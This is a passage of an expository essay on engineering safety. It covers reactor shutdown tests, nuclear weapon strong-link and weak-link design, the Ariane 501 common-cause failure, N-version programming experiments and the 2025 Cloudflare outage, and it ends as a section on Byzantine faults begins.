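The High Temperature Engineering Test Reactor (HTTR) of the Japan Atomic Energy Agency (JAEA) is also cooled by helium, but its coated particles sit in fixed graphite blocks. It produces 30 megawatts of heat. In late March 2024, its operators stopped all three helium circulators at full power and held the control rods where they were. Nagasumi, Hasegawa and colleagues (2025), in *Achievement of Safety Demonstration Tests Using HTTR*, report that power fell below 1 per cent in about 13 minutes.

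After about 14 hours, the chain reaction started again. The core had cooled and xenon, a fission product that absorbs neutrons, had decayed, which slowly raised reactivity. Power rose to about 2.5 per cent, then the renewed heating brought it down to a steady 1.2 per cent, or 0.36 megawatts. Water-cooled panels around the vessel were removing about 0.7 megawatts, which was more than enough. JAEA's *Experiment to Demonstrate That HTGR Stabilizes the Safety State* (2025) gives a calculated fuel temperature of about 800°C by then, against a design limit of 1,600°C.

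The restart shows that a shutdown by feedback lasts only while the core stays hot. It gives the operators many hours, but they must still insert the rods or absorb the neutrons in some other way to stop the chain reaction permanently. At HTTR they did so after 16.5 hours. The licence conditions allowed 17 hours, because calculations showed that the fuel might later exceed its limit for normal operation, though not its design limit.

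The panels ran throughout the full-power test. In January 2022 the operators had switched them off as well, but with the reactor at only 9 megawatts, as OECD NEA's *LOFC* records. Set side by side, the tests in the three countries leave a gap:

| Test | Starting power | Control rods | Heat removal that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBR-II, loss of flow, 1986 | 100% | Not inserted | Natural circulation and a battery-powered pump |
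| EBR-II, loss of heat sink, 1986 | 100% | Not inserted | Main pumps, moving heat into the pool |
| HTR-PM, 2023 | 80% | Inserted | Passive cooling around the vessel |
| HTTR, 2022 | 30% | Held in place | Natural heat loss only |
| HTTR, 2024 | 100% | Held in place | Water-cooled panels |

No test combined full power, idle control rods and the loss of every cooling system, so only calculations cover that case. They may well be right, since they predicted the other cases well.

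### Faults that the feedback does not cover

Before the EBR-II tests, the team worked out what would happen if something else went wrong during one of them. A control rod that kept withdrawing could easily have overpowered the feedback and overheated the fuel, so the team disconnected the rod motors. If both pumps had stopped abruptly during a high-power test, the reactor would have needed the special scram. The only likely common cause the team found was a loss of power to the site, and in that case the inertia of the spinning machinery would have let the pumps run down slowly. EBR-II could therefore survive a loss of flow without a scram, assuming that the pumps ran down slowly and no rod moved. Those assumptions are still a fault model, though a much broader one than a list of broken parts.

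In tests between 2002 and 2006, HTTR's operators withdrew its central pair of control rods by up to 40 millimetres, at up to 80 per cent power. Each time, the power jumped, fell back and settled slightly above its starting level, without a scram. Faster withdrawals gave higher peaks because the large mass of graphite warmed slowly. These withdrawals were small, so the results do not apply to a rod that leaves the core entirely.

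Other faults change the materials that the natural protection depends on. In HTR-PM, the water in the steam generator is at a higher pressure than the helium, so a leaking tube can let steam into the core. Steam raises the reactivity, corrodes the graphite and can open the safety valves. The designers placed the steam generator lower than the reactor and gave it isolation valves and pressure relief, which are ordinary engineered defences. Air also attacks hot graphite, but GRS considers serious damage relatively unlikely because a strong draught through the core would need two leaks at once. In a sodium-cooled reactor, the comparable hazard is the coolant, which burns in air and reacts violently with water.

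These faults are of a different kind from those the fault model covers. A hotter core or a longer power cut would not cause them, so the cooling tests could not reveal them.

### What "inherently safe" can mean

*Analyzing the Role of Values and Ideals* traces the history of the term, which has had at least two meanings. Alvin Weinberg, an American pioneer of reactor design, used it for reactors that rely on passive safety, and accepted that such a reactor might still have an accident about once in a billion reactor-years. The IAEA applied it only to parts or features of a reactor, and only if they cannot fail at all.

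GRS applies the stricter meaning to HTR-PM, describing it as a reactor with inherently safe characteristics rather than an inherently safe reactor. A characteristic is inherently safe with respect to a particular accident that the design rules out. HTR-PM has such a characteristic for core melt after a loss of cooling, but not for corrosion after a steam leak. IFLScience's headline calls the reactor "meltdown proof", which could lead readers to think it is safe in every accident. Naming the accident avoids that misreading and makes the claim one that a test can support or refute.

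### The price in power density

Passive cooling limits how much power a gas-cooled reactor can produce for its size. Dong (2025), in *Testing the feasibility of multi-module HTR NPP*, puts the usual ceiling at about 200 megawatts of heat per pebble-bed module. Even at HTR-PM's 250 megawatts, matching one ordinary 3,000-megawatt reactor would take twelve modules, each with its own vessel, blower and steam generator. Lyman (2021), in *"Advanced" Isn't Always Better*, a critical assessment for the Union of Concerned Scientists, notes more generally that a larger core with the same power is easier to cool in an accident but may cost more.

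HTR-PM's developers estimate that its electricity costs about 20 per cent more than that of commercial pressurised-water plants, and they expect mass production of identical modules to close the gap. The figure is a poor measure of the cost of safety, because a first plant is expensive for other reasons too, and a design without emergency core cooling needs less of some equipment.

EBR-II could have a small core because sodium removes heat so well, but its designers had to keep the sodium away from air and water for thirty years.

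### Leaving out the pressure-tight building

Most power reactors stand inside a strong, sealed containment. HTR-PM has a *functional containment*, in which several barriers together limit the release of radioactive material, and the coatings on the fuel particles hold back most of it. If a pipe breaks, the escaping helium leaves the building through filters and carries small amounts of radioactive material with it. Any later release would be at low pressure and so easy to filter.

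The fuel particles show the value of graceful degradation on a very fine scale. Each reactor holds about five billion of them, and a defective one can release only its own contents, so the release grows with the number of failures. If one in 100,000 leaks, that is 50,000 particles, but they hold only 0.001 per cent of the fuel.

That reasoning assumes the particles fail independently. Overheating beyond their limit or a severe leak of air into the reactor could damage many at once, and there would be no pressure-tight building to contain the release. The tests at Shidao Bay stayed about 700°C below the limit, so they don't show how steeply the release would rise above it. GRS notes that a functional containment allows a small release even in an accident at the third level of defence in depth, and that the building is therefore not a real barrier.

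Lyman sees a key question about any new reactor as how much extra defence in depth regulators will require to make up for the lack of operating experience. HTTR has an eighth of the power of one HTR-PM reactor, but it does have a containment vessel. American reviewers of PRISM considered leaving out a conventional containment partly because a prototype could first demonstrate how the reactor performed. Relying on a demonstration is reasonable for a loss of cooling, which engineers can test on a real plant without harming it. It is much harder to do for steam or air in a hot core, because the test could ruin the reactor, and a sealed building might matter most in those accidents.

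## Nuclear weapons: safety in accidents that cannot be listed

Engineers tested how the EBR-II and HTR-PM reactors respond to a loss of cooling by switching the cooling off. No single test can show how a nuclear weapon would respond to every possible accident. The weapon must not detonate in an air crash, a fuel fire, a lightning strike or any combination of them, and nobody can list all the combinations. Brown and Takahashi (2018), in *Philosophical Approaches to Safety for High Hazard Facilities*, call safety "a problem of infinite scope". They add that the largest event may not be the most severe one.

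Both work at Sandia National Laboratories, which engineers the non-nuclear parts of American nuclear weapons. A weapon must always work if the president authorises its use and never otherwise, a task Sandia calls "always/never". The protection against accidents must therefore still allow authorised use.

### Safety assumptions in the 1950s

In early American bombs, the nuclear material sat in a separate capsule, which the crew inserted shortly before use. Without the capsule, a crash could set off the bomb's conventional explosive but could not cause a nuclear explosion. In the late 1950s, the military wanted weapons that were ready for immediate use, so designers began to seal the nuclear material inside. Safety then depended on switches and wiring that kept electricity away from the detonators.

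*The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices* (Plummer and Greenwood, 1998) describes how engineers assessed these weapons. They assumed that soldered joints would melt in a fire and break the circuit, and that a short circuit to ground would disable the weapon. They built large tables of probabilities on these assumptions and modeled one kind of accident at a time.

In 1958, a briefing officer told President Eisenhower that the probability of an accidental detonation "approaches zero", according to the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014). A 1959 Sandia study was more cautious and described safety as "a matter of playing percentages".

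Some of the assumptions had no technical basis. For example, a short circuit could cause further faults instead of disabling the weapon. As Plummer and Greenwood put it, engineers expected insulation charred or solder melted in the accident to serve as a safety device, when they should have designed one.

### The Goldsboro accident

On 24 January 1961, a B-52 bomber carrying two hydrogen bombs of about 4 megatons each broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, after its right wing failed. The aircraft was on airborne alert, a programme that kept nuclear-armed bombers in the air around the clock. According to two Sandia reports published by the National Security Archive (2022), the breakup pulled the safety pins out of one bomb, which then went through its normal arming sequence as it fell. Its parachute opened and it landed almost intact. It did not detonate because one switch was in the "safe"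 position.

The other bomb's parachute did not open, so its sequence stopped earlier. The impact turned its switch to "armed" but also broke the contacts inside. That bomb was not close to detonating, but it showed that a crash could move the same kind of switch that had protected the first one.

In a 1969 memo, the Sandia engineer Parker Jones counted four safety mechanisms on the first bomb. The breakup and fall had damaged or activated three of them. Jones described the fourth as a "simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" (quoted in Weaver, *One in a Million, Given the Accident*). This switch arguably worked as intended, but Jones pointed out that weapons had flown with it in the wrong position because of shorted wires or human error. Twenty-five switches of this general type operated inadvertently between 1961 and 1981, according to the slides for Donnell's *A Robust Approach to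 Nuclear Weapon Safety* (2011).

The accident also exposed a gap in the fault model. Some safety devices of the period sensed acceleration or air pressure so that a weapon could arm only under the conditions of a real attack. These devices could detect that a bomb was in flight rather than in storage, but even when they worked correctly, they could not detect whether the crew had dropped it or it had fallen out of a broken aircraft.

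In a second accident, in December 1964, a bomber carrying five nuclear weapons slid off an icy taxiway at Bunker Hill air base in Indiana and caught fire. *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme* (Wolfgang, 2012) notes that the weapons went from extreme cold to intense heat, which their designers had not anticipated. The paper version of Donnell's *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* concludes that designers should expect fire, crushing, shock and stray electricity to occur together, or one after another in the worst possible order.

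### Three principles

In 1968, the Pentagon official Carl Walske required that the probability of an accidental nuclear detonation not exceed one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, or one in a million in any one accident. Sandia's new safety group found that existing methods could not show whether a weapon met these limits.

The accident record was far too short to show how unlikely a nuclear detonation was in an accident. American nuclear weapons were involved in 32 accidents between 1950 and 1980, and none caused a nuclear detonation. Even if all 32 had involved the same type of weapon, that record would be consistent, at 95 per cent confidence, with a detonation probability as high as 9 per cent per accident.

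The group therefore studied how components behaved in fires and other severe conditions. Weaver reports that wires from opposite sides of a warhead could touch, circuit boards could melt and connect the wrong places, and an impact could force switches closed. The engineers concluded that they could not predict how ordinary parts would respond to every accident. Instead, they would add a few parts whose response they could predict. By the early 1970s they had settled on three principles:

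- *Isolation* means keeping the parts needed for a detonation behind barriers that block any energy able to set them off.
- *Incompatibility* means using signals for deliberate use that an accident is extremely unlikely to reproduce. Wolfgang gives the example of avoiding a standard commercial supply voltage.
- *Inoperability* means that a part the weapon needs will fail permanently before the barriers do.

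A perfect barrier would make a weapon safe but useless, so the barrier includes a switch called the *strong link*, a rugged device that should stay in its safe state even when an accident damages it. The strong link lets energy through only after receiving the *unique signal*, a complex pattern of pulses. A fall like the one at Goldsboro can move a weapon the way an attack would, but Plummer and Greenwood put the odds of an accident producing the right pattern at far less than one in a million. The weapon does not store the pattern, which it receives only when the crew deliberately arms it. If a wrong pattern arrives, the strong link locks.

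The *weak link* is a component that the weapon needs in order to detonate and that fails permanently under fairly mild accident conditions. Wolfgang compares it to the small tube in a fire sprinkler, which has to melt long before the steel head does. Helton, Johnson and Oberkampf (2004), in *Probability of Loss of Assured Safety in Temperature Dependent Systems*, point out that the term "weak link failure" is odd because the failure counts as a success.

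### Why the order of failure matters

Donnell's slides illustrate the principles with a fire. The weak link fails at 300°F, or about 150°C, and the strong link fails at 1,100°F, or about 590°C. If both are at the same temperature, there are three possibilities:

| Temperature of both links | Weak link | Strong link | What prevents a detonation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 150°C | Works | Holds | The barrier keeps energy out |
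| 150°C to 590°C | Dead | Holds | The barrier, and the loss of a necessary part |
| Above 590°C | Dead | May fail | The loss of a necessary part |

The weapon is safe in every row. It makes no difference what is burning, how fast the temperature rises or how long the fire lasts, because nothing can reach 590°C without first passing 150°C. If *t*ᵥᵥ is the time at which the weak link fails and *t*ₛ the time at which the strong link fails, the designer has to show only that

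tᵥᵥ < tₛ

Without a weak link, the barrier would have a cliff edge at 590°C, and strengthening it would only raise that temperature. The weak link disables the weapon before the barrier fails, which makes that failure much less dangerous.

The two kinds of link also cover different accidents. If a power line falls on a weapon without causing a fire, the weak link survives, and the strong links must keep the current out. If the power line also starts a fire, the strong links hold until the weak link melts, and the designer does not need to know when that will happen.

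### When the order could reverse

The table assumes that both links heat up together, but in a fire on one side of the weapon, the strong link might be much hotter than the weak link. In Sandia's illustration, starting from 20°C, the weak link fails after warming by about 130°C and the strong link after warming by about 570°C. The strong link would fail first only if it warmed more than four times as much as the weak link in the same time.

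That is a generous margin, but it depends on where the parts are. Ideally, designers put the two links side by side. Plummer and Greenwood acknowledge that the links were not always close together in the first generation, and that a local hot spot could defeat the strong link first.

Failure temperatures also vary from one part to the next. Helton and colleagues therefore calculate the probability that the strong link fails before the weak link. In an example with invented numbers, both links start at 100°C and the strong link warms 5 per cent faster. The weak link fails between 200°C and 600°C and the strong link between 500°C and 1,000°C, with all temperatures in each range equally likely.

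When the strong link reaches a temperature *T*, the weak link has reached

100 + (T − 100) / 1.05

This is below 600°C only if *T* is below 625°C, so only the quarter of strong links that fail between 500°C and 625°C can fail first. Across that quarter, the chance that the weak link is still working falls from 30 per cent to zero and averages about 15 per cent. A quarter of 15 per cent gives the answer of 3.7 per cent.

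Most of this risk comes from the overlap between the two ranges. If both links warmed at the same rate, the probability would still be 2.5 per cent. If every weak link failed by 400°C, the probability would be zero unless the strong link warmed more than a third faster than the weak link. Designers can therefore tolerate uncertainty about the fire if they control the failure temperatures well.

Helton and colleagues call failure in the wrong order a "loss of assured safety". The weapon might still not detonate, but its designers could no longer rely on the weak link to prevent a detonation. *Evidence Theory Representations for Properties Associated With Weak Link/ Strong Link Systems*, by Brooks, Darby and Helton, measures the margin as the gap in time or temperature between the failures of the two links. Unlike a flood wall's margin, this gap is between two parts of the same system, so designers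 can increase it without knowing how severe the accident will be.

A part that melts gives no protection in a crash without a fire. Weaver says that designs typically include at least a weak link for heat, and that the approach encourages others, such as one for crushing. Designers must still name the kinds of stress that might occur, but they no longer need to list the accidents that might cause them.

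### Fewer assumptions, but not none

In *Modern U.S. Nuclear Weapon System Safety Design Process*, Brewer (2018) writes that Sandia aims for a design that needs "the fewest specific environment assumptions". Brewer ranks inherent safety as "best", passive safety as "good" and active safety as "fine". The last two rankings hold only if the underlying physics is solid in the relevant conditions. A bomb without its nuclear capsule is inherently safe. A physical barrier is passive, and a car's air bag is active because something has to trigger it.

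The weak link does not fit neatly into this ranking. Brewer defines an active feature as one that relies on a change of state. A weak link has to melt, so it is active by that definition, yet he describes it as acting passively. It is passive in the same sense as the cooling of EBR-II and HTR-PM, because it needs no power, signal or operator.

To meet Walske's limits, Sandia uses three safety subsystems and assigns each a failure probability of one in 1,000. Two protect the weapon in accidents, and multiplying their probabilities gives one in a million. The third brings the figure for normal conditions to one in a billion.

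Even a failure probability of one in 1,000 is hard to demonstrate. Brewer calculates that it would take about 700 tests without a failure to be 50 per cent confident of that figure for one subsystem under one set of conditions, because 0.999 multiplied by itself 700 times is about 0.5. Testing directly for one in a million would take about 700,000 tests. Sandia therefore says that its weapons' safety is "asserted", on the basis of physics, limited testing, quality control and expert judgement.

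The multiplication is valid only if the subsystems fail independently. Suppose one accident in 100,000 defeats both accident subsystems through a shared cause, the kind of failure that destroyed the Ariane 501 rocket. The combined probability is then about 11 in a million, 11 times the limit. Brewer (2014), in *Nuclear Safety Design Principles & the Concept of Independence*, warns analysts not to rely on independence without a rigorous technical reason. He recommends layers that differ in their materials, energy, timing and location, but accepts that judging independence from sparse data is partly subjective.

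Donnell makes a stronger claim for the approach, defining assured safety as safety "regardless of the accident scenario", including scenarios the designers never considered. Donnell concedes in the same paper that some aspects of a design never achieve the perfection this implies. Brewer's aim of making the fewest assumptions is easier to defend, because it still lets engineers ask which assumptions remain.

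### Slow adoption and the cost in reliability

The first strong links date from the early 1970s, but most weapons in the stockpile did not have them. In 1974, Sandia's vice president Glenn Fowler wrote that seven types of air-delivered weapon needed to be retired or refitted. His staff showed officials a board of burned and crushed components. According to a history by the former Sandia official William Stevens, defense officials reacted angrily, and the Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission mostly delayed acting.

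Reviewers conducting a formal review in the mid-1970s could not calculate how unsafe a weapon was in some accidents. Senior officials chose further studies and gradual replacement, reasoning that no accidental detonation had ever occurred. Weaver reports that only half of the stockpile had the new safety features by 1990. In 1998, the oldest weapons still had no strong links that required a unique signal, and some had little or no room for them. Wolfgang wrote in 2012 that all modern American weapons followed the principles.

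Changing how the military used the weapons was much quicker. The United States ended airborne alert the day after a B-52 carrying four nuclear weapons crashed near Thule, Greenland, in January 1968. This reduced the number of weapons exposed to air crashes without altering any of them.

Some of the resistance to new safety devices was about reliability, because each added device can fail when the military wants the weapon to work. The Army objected to an extra switch in missile warheads for this reason in the late 1950s. A strong link that locks after a garbled signal disables the weapon, as does a weak link that fails in ordinary use.

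Designers specify "normal" environments, in which the weapon must work, and "abnormal" ones, in which it only has to stay safe. The weak link must survive all normal environments and fail before the strong link in abnormal ones. Designers have to define the boundary between the two exactly, although the rest of the approach is meant to avoid such exact specifications. A mistake in the boundary could disable a weapon unnecessarily, but that is far less harmful than a detonation.

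### Losing function without causing harm

In the fire example, the weapon's ability to work falls from full to zero at about 150°C, a cliff edge that the designers created deliberately. The risk of a nuclear detonation does not jump at that temperature. A graph of performance alone would make the weapon look brittle because it would leave out that risk.

An impact can set off a bomb's conventional explosive directly, and strong and weak links in the firing system do not prevent this. In 1966, a B-52 and a refuelling aircraft collided over Palomares, Spain, and the explosive in two bombs went off when they hit the ground. The explosions scattered radioactive material, and the United States removed about 1,400 tons of contaminated soil and vegetation.

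The approach also works only if the system is harmless once it stops working. Donnell's slides extend the idea of assured safety to nuclear reactors, dams and power grids, but these can cause harm by stopping. A reactor still needs cooling after it shuts down, as at Fukushima Daiichi. A dam has to keep holding back water, and a grid that disconnects itself leaves hospitals on their emergency generators. In these systems, a part that reliably fails first can remove one hazard, but the designers must also keep the essential functions running.

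## Ariane 501 and the failure of identical backups

A nuclear weapon that stops working becomes harmless, but a rocket that loses its guidance in flight does not, so rockets carry spare guidance equipment. Europe's Ariane 5 rocket first flew on 4 June 1996, on flight 501 from Kourou in French Guiana. Its two identical guidance units shut down for the same reason less than a tenth of a second apart, and the rocket broke up seconds later. It was carrying four satellites meant to study interactions between the Earth and the Sun, according to the European Space Agency's *Flight 501 failure* (1996). In *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), Le Lann put the loss at about 370 million dollars and a year's delay.

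### How both units stopped

Each unit was an *inertial reference system*, which measures a rocket's orientation and movement with gyroscopes and accelerometers. An onboard computer used these measurements to steer the rocket by swivelling the engine nozzles. One unit was active, and the other ran alongside it with the same hardware and software. If the active unit failed, the onboard computer would immediately switch to the other.

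The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to a number conversion. The software in each unit calculated a value that depended on the rocket's horizontal velocity, then converted it from a 64-bit format to a 16-bit integer, which can only hold whole numbers from −32,768 to 32,767. About 37 seconds after the main engine ignited, the value became too large for the 16-bit integer. The processor raised an *exception*, a signal that it could not carry out an instruction. The programmers had not protected this conversion, so the unit followed its general rule for exceptions. It reported a failure, saved a record of what had happened and stopped its processor.

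The backup unit failed first, and the active unit failed about a twentieth of a second later, so the onboard computer had nothing to switch to. The active unit had sent out a diagnostic pattern, which the onboard computer read as flight data. To correct a deviation that had not happened, the computer swivelled the nozzles as far as they would go. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel, and the force of the air tore the boosters from the main stage. This set off the self-destruct system, which worked as designed.

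The rocket did not need the number, which came from the alignment function. This function works out which way the unit is facing while the rocket stands on the launch pad. On the older Ariane 4, it kept running for 50 seconds after the unit entered flight mode, so that the launch team could restart a countdown stopped in its last seconds without repeating the alignment, which took at least 45 minutes. They used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and did not need the feature, but its engineers kept it so that the two rockets would share the same software. On flight 501, the function would have switched off about ten seconds after the failure.

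### A margin inherited from Ariane 4

The engineers had looked for this kind of error and found seven variables that could cause it. They protected four and left the other three unprotected, both to keep the processor's workload below 80 per cent and because they reasoned that these values were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety.

The engineers' assumption about horizontal velocity was right for Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast. The project partners had agreed to leave the new rocket's trajectory out of the inertial reference unit's specification, so nobody tested the unit against it. Simulations of the whole flight used a software model instead of the real units. The Inquiry Board concluded that a ground test with simulated accelerations would have revealed the problem.

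Like a flood higher than its wall, the value was larger than the design allowed. The cliff edge was exact, since both units worked perfectly at 32,767 and stopped just above it.

### A response designed for broken hardware

The designers chose to stop the processor after any exception. The Inquiry Board attributes this to a "culture within the Ariane programme of only addressing random hardware failures". Under that fault model, an exception means that a component in one unit has broken. That unit should stop because it may send bad data and the other unit is almost certainly working.

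That reasoning holds for random failures, which occur independently in each unit. But both units contained the same design fault and received the same input, so if one failed, the other would certainly fail too. On flight 501, the response to the exception switched off what the board calls "two still healthy critical units".

This was a common-cause failure, like the loss of the diesel generators at Fukushima Daiichi. In such a failure, a shared cause makes redundant units fail so close together in time that none can take over from the others. The cause may be external, such as a flood, or the loss of a supply that all the units depend on. It may also be a mistake built into every unit, which does no harm until a particular input triggers it.

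The remedy depends on the cause. Putting diesel generators in different buildings can protect them from a flood, but Ariane's units would have failed even at opposite ends of the rocket, because both were measuring the same flight. Only two kinds of change could have helped against a shared design fault: having the units respond to the exception without stopping, or giving them different designs.

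### Best-effort data or silence

The board's recommendation R3 is that no sensor should be allowed "to stop sending best effort data". On flight 501, the software could have replaced the oversized value with the largest one that fitted, or stopped the alignment function and left the rest of the program running. The units would then have kept measuring the rocket's orientation, and the only loss would have been an unneeded number. Restarting a stopped unit was not an option because it could not easily recalculate its orientation in flight.

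R3 goes too far as a general rule, because a faulty sensor that keeps sending data can do more harm than one that stops. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011) describes such a case. On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet when one of its three inertial units began to send brief false values, including some for the angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the air. If one reading jumped away from the others, the flight computers ignored it and used a stored value for 1.2 seconds. Two false readings 1.2 seconds apart got past this filter, and the computers pushed the nose down. The movement threw almost everyone without a seat belt against the ceiling and injured at least 119 people.

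The other two units worked normally throughout, so the aircraft would have been safer if the faulty one had stopped. The filter's own fault model covered a single false reading but not a second one at that interval. This was the only time the flaw had pushed the nose down in more than 28 million flight hours on this family of aircraft.

Stopping is the better choice if a healthy unit can take over or if the whole system has a harmless state. On a Swedish railway that used two different control programs, the signals turned red whenever the programs disagreed. A rocket in flight has no harmless state, so if no healthy unit remains, even a poor estimate of the rocket's orientation is better than none.

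An exception can come from a broken chip or from a design fault in both units, and the unit cannot distinguish the two. As a compromise, the unit can keep sending data but mark it as doubtful, so that the receiving computer uses it only when it has nothing better. This works when the unit detects the error, as Ariane's units did. The Qantas unit marked its orientation data as invalid but sent the false angles of attack as valid, because none of its built-in tests could detect that kind of error.

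### Twenty-seven programs for one task

The other remedy for a shared design fault is to give each unit different software. In *N-version programming*, separate teams each write a program from the same specification. The programs run in parallel, and the system uses the answer most of them give. Advocates expected a large gain in reliability because they assumed separately written programs would fail independently.

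*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* reports Knight and Leveson's 1984 test of that assumption. Students at the University of Virginia wrote nine programs and students at the University of California, Irvine, wrote eighteen, with instructions not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to decide from simulated radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each also had to pass its own set of 200 random test cases, so that the tests would not remove the same mistakes from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million new cases and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

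Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed in just under 1 per cent of cases. But at least two programs failed together in 1,255 cases, and in two of those cases eight failed. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates imply about 126 such cases. The difference is about 100 standard deviations, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99 per cent level.

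In one pair of programs, the Virginia program failed 323 times, and the California program failed on all of those cases. The California program failed in fewer than one in 1,000 cases overall, so if the two had failed independently, they would be expected to share about 0.3 failures.

Some programmers had made the same mistake. Four of them compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. But programs can also fail together without sharing a mistake, if some inputs are harder than others. Knight and Leveson cite work on such coincident errors by Eckhardt and Lee, whose model explains why. Let θ be the share of all possible programs that fail on a given input. The chance that one program fails is the average of θ over all inputs. Two separately written programs both fail on that input with probability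 θ², so over all inputs

P(both fail) = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The programs fail independently only if the variance is zero, meaning every input is equally hard. Suppose that 10 per cent of programs fail on each of the hardest 1 per cent of inputs, and none fail on the rest. One program then fails in one case in 1,000. Two programs fail together in one case in 10,000, compared with one in a million if their failures were independent.

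### What the experiment implies for diverse software

Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, a leading advocate of N-version programming, rejected the experiment as a test of the method. He and some of his former students argued that the programs were casual classroom work and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. In their own study of six programs, they removed 82 faults before accepting the programs and found only one identical pair among them.

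Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that counting identical faults does not show how often programs fail together, and that the rival study had not tested independence. The rival study's 64-page specification also dictated much of the design, partly so that the system could compare intermediate results, and this made the programs more alike. A NASA study of 20 programs from four universities did test independence and also rejected it. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, which covers that study, explains that hardware can wear out independently, but that independence cannot simply be assumed for design faults in software.

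Knight and Leveson also disagreed with a critic about whether a multi-version system fails when it gives no result. The critic argued that the system has not failed if most of its programs give different wrong answers, because it then gives no wrong result. Knight and Leveson replied that, by this standard, a program that always aborted would be perfectly reliable. The critic's definition would suit the Swedish railway, where trains can safely stop, but not a rocket, which needs working control throughout its flight.

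Knight and Leveson's results support using diverse software, but not assuming that its failures are independent. On average, a single program failed in about 700 cases per million, and a group of three failed in about 40, compared with about 1 if failures had been independent. Diversity therefore made the system roughly 18 times as reliable, a large gain but far less than independence would have given. Knight and Leveson claimed only that independence did not hold for their problem, not that the method doesn't work. Their programs were short, at about 1,000 lines or fewer, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. In 2005, *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, by Cai, Lyu and Vouk, still described the correlation of faults as debatable.

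Cost has limited the method's use, because writing several versions costs several times as much as writing one. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that large language models have made programs much cheaper to write and that people are again experimenting with many versions. But cheaper versions are not necessarily independent, and those from the same model might share even more mistakes than the students' programs did.

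Diverse software might not have saved Ariane 501 either. Two teams would have worked from the same specification, which left out the new trajectory, and both might have decided that 16 bits were enough.

### The Cloudflare outage of November 2025

A similar failure stopped many more identical programs on 18 November 2025. Cloudflare is an American company whose servers relay traffic for many websites and help filter out automated visitors, or bots. Its software scores each request using a file of features, the traits that help tell bots from people. The company generated a new file every five minutes and sent it to its whole network. The software had room for 200 features, and the file normally contained about 60.

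Cloudflare (2025) explains that a change to database permissions filled the file with duplicate entries and pushed it over the limit. The software detected the excess, but the programmers had not written code to handle it, so the software crashed. Visitors to websites that relied on Cloudflare saw error pages. Good and bad files alternated at first, so the network kept recovering and failing again, and engineers suspected an attack. They restored most traffic in about three hours.

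As on Ariane 501, the limit seemed to have a comfortable margin, every copy of the software received the same input, and a fault in a secondary function stopped the main one. Unlike Ariane's engineers, Cloudflare's could replace the file and restart the servers.

Some customers were still on an older version of the software, which kept running but gave every request a score of zero. Websites that did not use the scores were unaffected, but those that used them to block bots turned away genuine visitors. Continuing with a wrong score therefore did less harm overall than crashing.

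Cloudflare's recovery plan, *Code Orange* (2025), identifies two places where the software could have degraded gracefully. The program that read the file could have used safe default settings, and the main software could have let traffic through when the bot module failed. Cloudflare announced in *Code Orange* (2026) that it had finished the work. A server that cannot read a new file now keeps using the last good one. If it has no good file, it lets traffic through without the bot check. For other functions, the company decided case by case whether reduced service was better than none.

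Most configuration changes now reach the network in stages, and an automatic system reverses them if problems appear. This makes otherwise identical servers temporarily diverse, because some run the old settings while others run the new ones. Cloudflare expects that a repeat of the November fault would affect only a small percentage of traffic. However, updates are slower, which matters because attackers change their methods quickly. Some bots will also get through whenever the check is off.

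### Whether the software was to blame

The Inquiry Board blamed the loss of Ariane 501 on "specification and design errors in the software" of the inertial units. Le Lann, a computer scientist at the French research institute INRIA, objected that the root cause lay in system engineering, the work of deciding what the whole system must do and dividing it into parts. The programmers had written a conversion that met their specification and worked on Ariane 4. Le Lann argued that system engineers should have supplied the range of horizontal velocities, which is a matter of physics. If a chip had done the same conversion with the same 16 bits, the rocket would have failed the same way, and the board would have called it a hardware error. The University of Bielefeld's *The Ariane 5 Failure* calls his argument compelling.

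The two accounts disagree mostly about the label, not the facts. The board itself reported that the partners had left trajectory data out of the specification, and that the supplier had designed the processor to stop because the specification required it. It also recommended including trajectory data in future specifications. The label matters because more careful programming from the same specification might not have prevented the loss.

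ESA's response covered both views. *Ariane-5*, by De Dalmau and Gigou, describes a plan with more than 40 actions and a new role of "Software Architect". Engineers had treated the software inside each piece of equipment as part of that equipment, and knew too little about its effects on the rest of the rocket. According to FlightGlobal's *Success of Ariane 5 buoys Europe despite low orbit*, the second Ariane 5 flew 16 months after the first, and its first stage shut down slightly early.

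Le Lann wanted engineers to state every assumption and prove the design correct before building it. That would have forced somebody to write down the range of velocities, but a proof based on Ariane 4's range would have been valid and still useless for Ariane 5. He also identified two assumptions about the units that nobody had stated: that at most one would fail, and that a failed unit would stop. On flight 501 both units failed, and instead of stopping, the active one sent the diagnostic pattern that steered the rocket off course. Tolerating units that send arbitrary wrong data takes a different design, in which several computers compare their results and vote.

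## Voting computers and the limit on faulty units

Ariane 5's engineers assumed that a failed guidance unit would stop. Computers can also fail in other ways, and the number of computers a system needs depends on which kinds of failure its designers allow for. Engineers commonly distinguish three classes of fault:

- A *crash fault* stops a unit for good. Everything it sent before then was correct.
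- An *omission fault* makes a unit skip some of the messages it should send or receive. The messages it does send are correct.
- A *Byzantine fault*, or arbitrary fault, can make a unit do anything, including sending different data to different receivers.

Each class includes the one before it. The third is named after a story about Byzantine generals who must agree on a plan by messenger, even though some are traitors.

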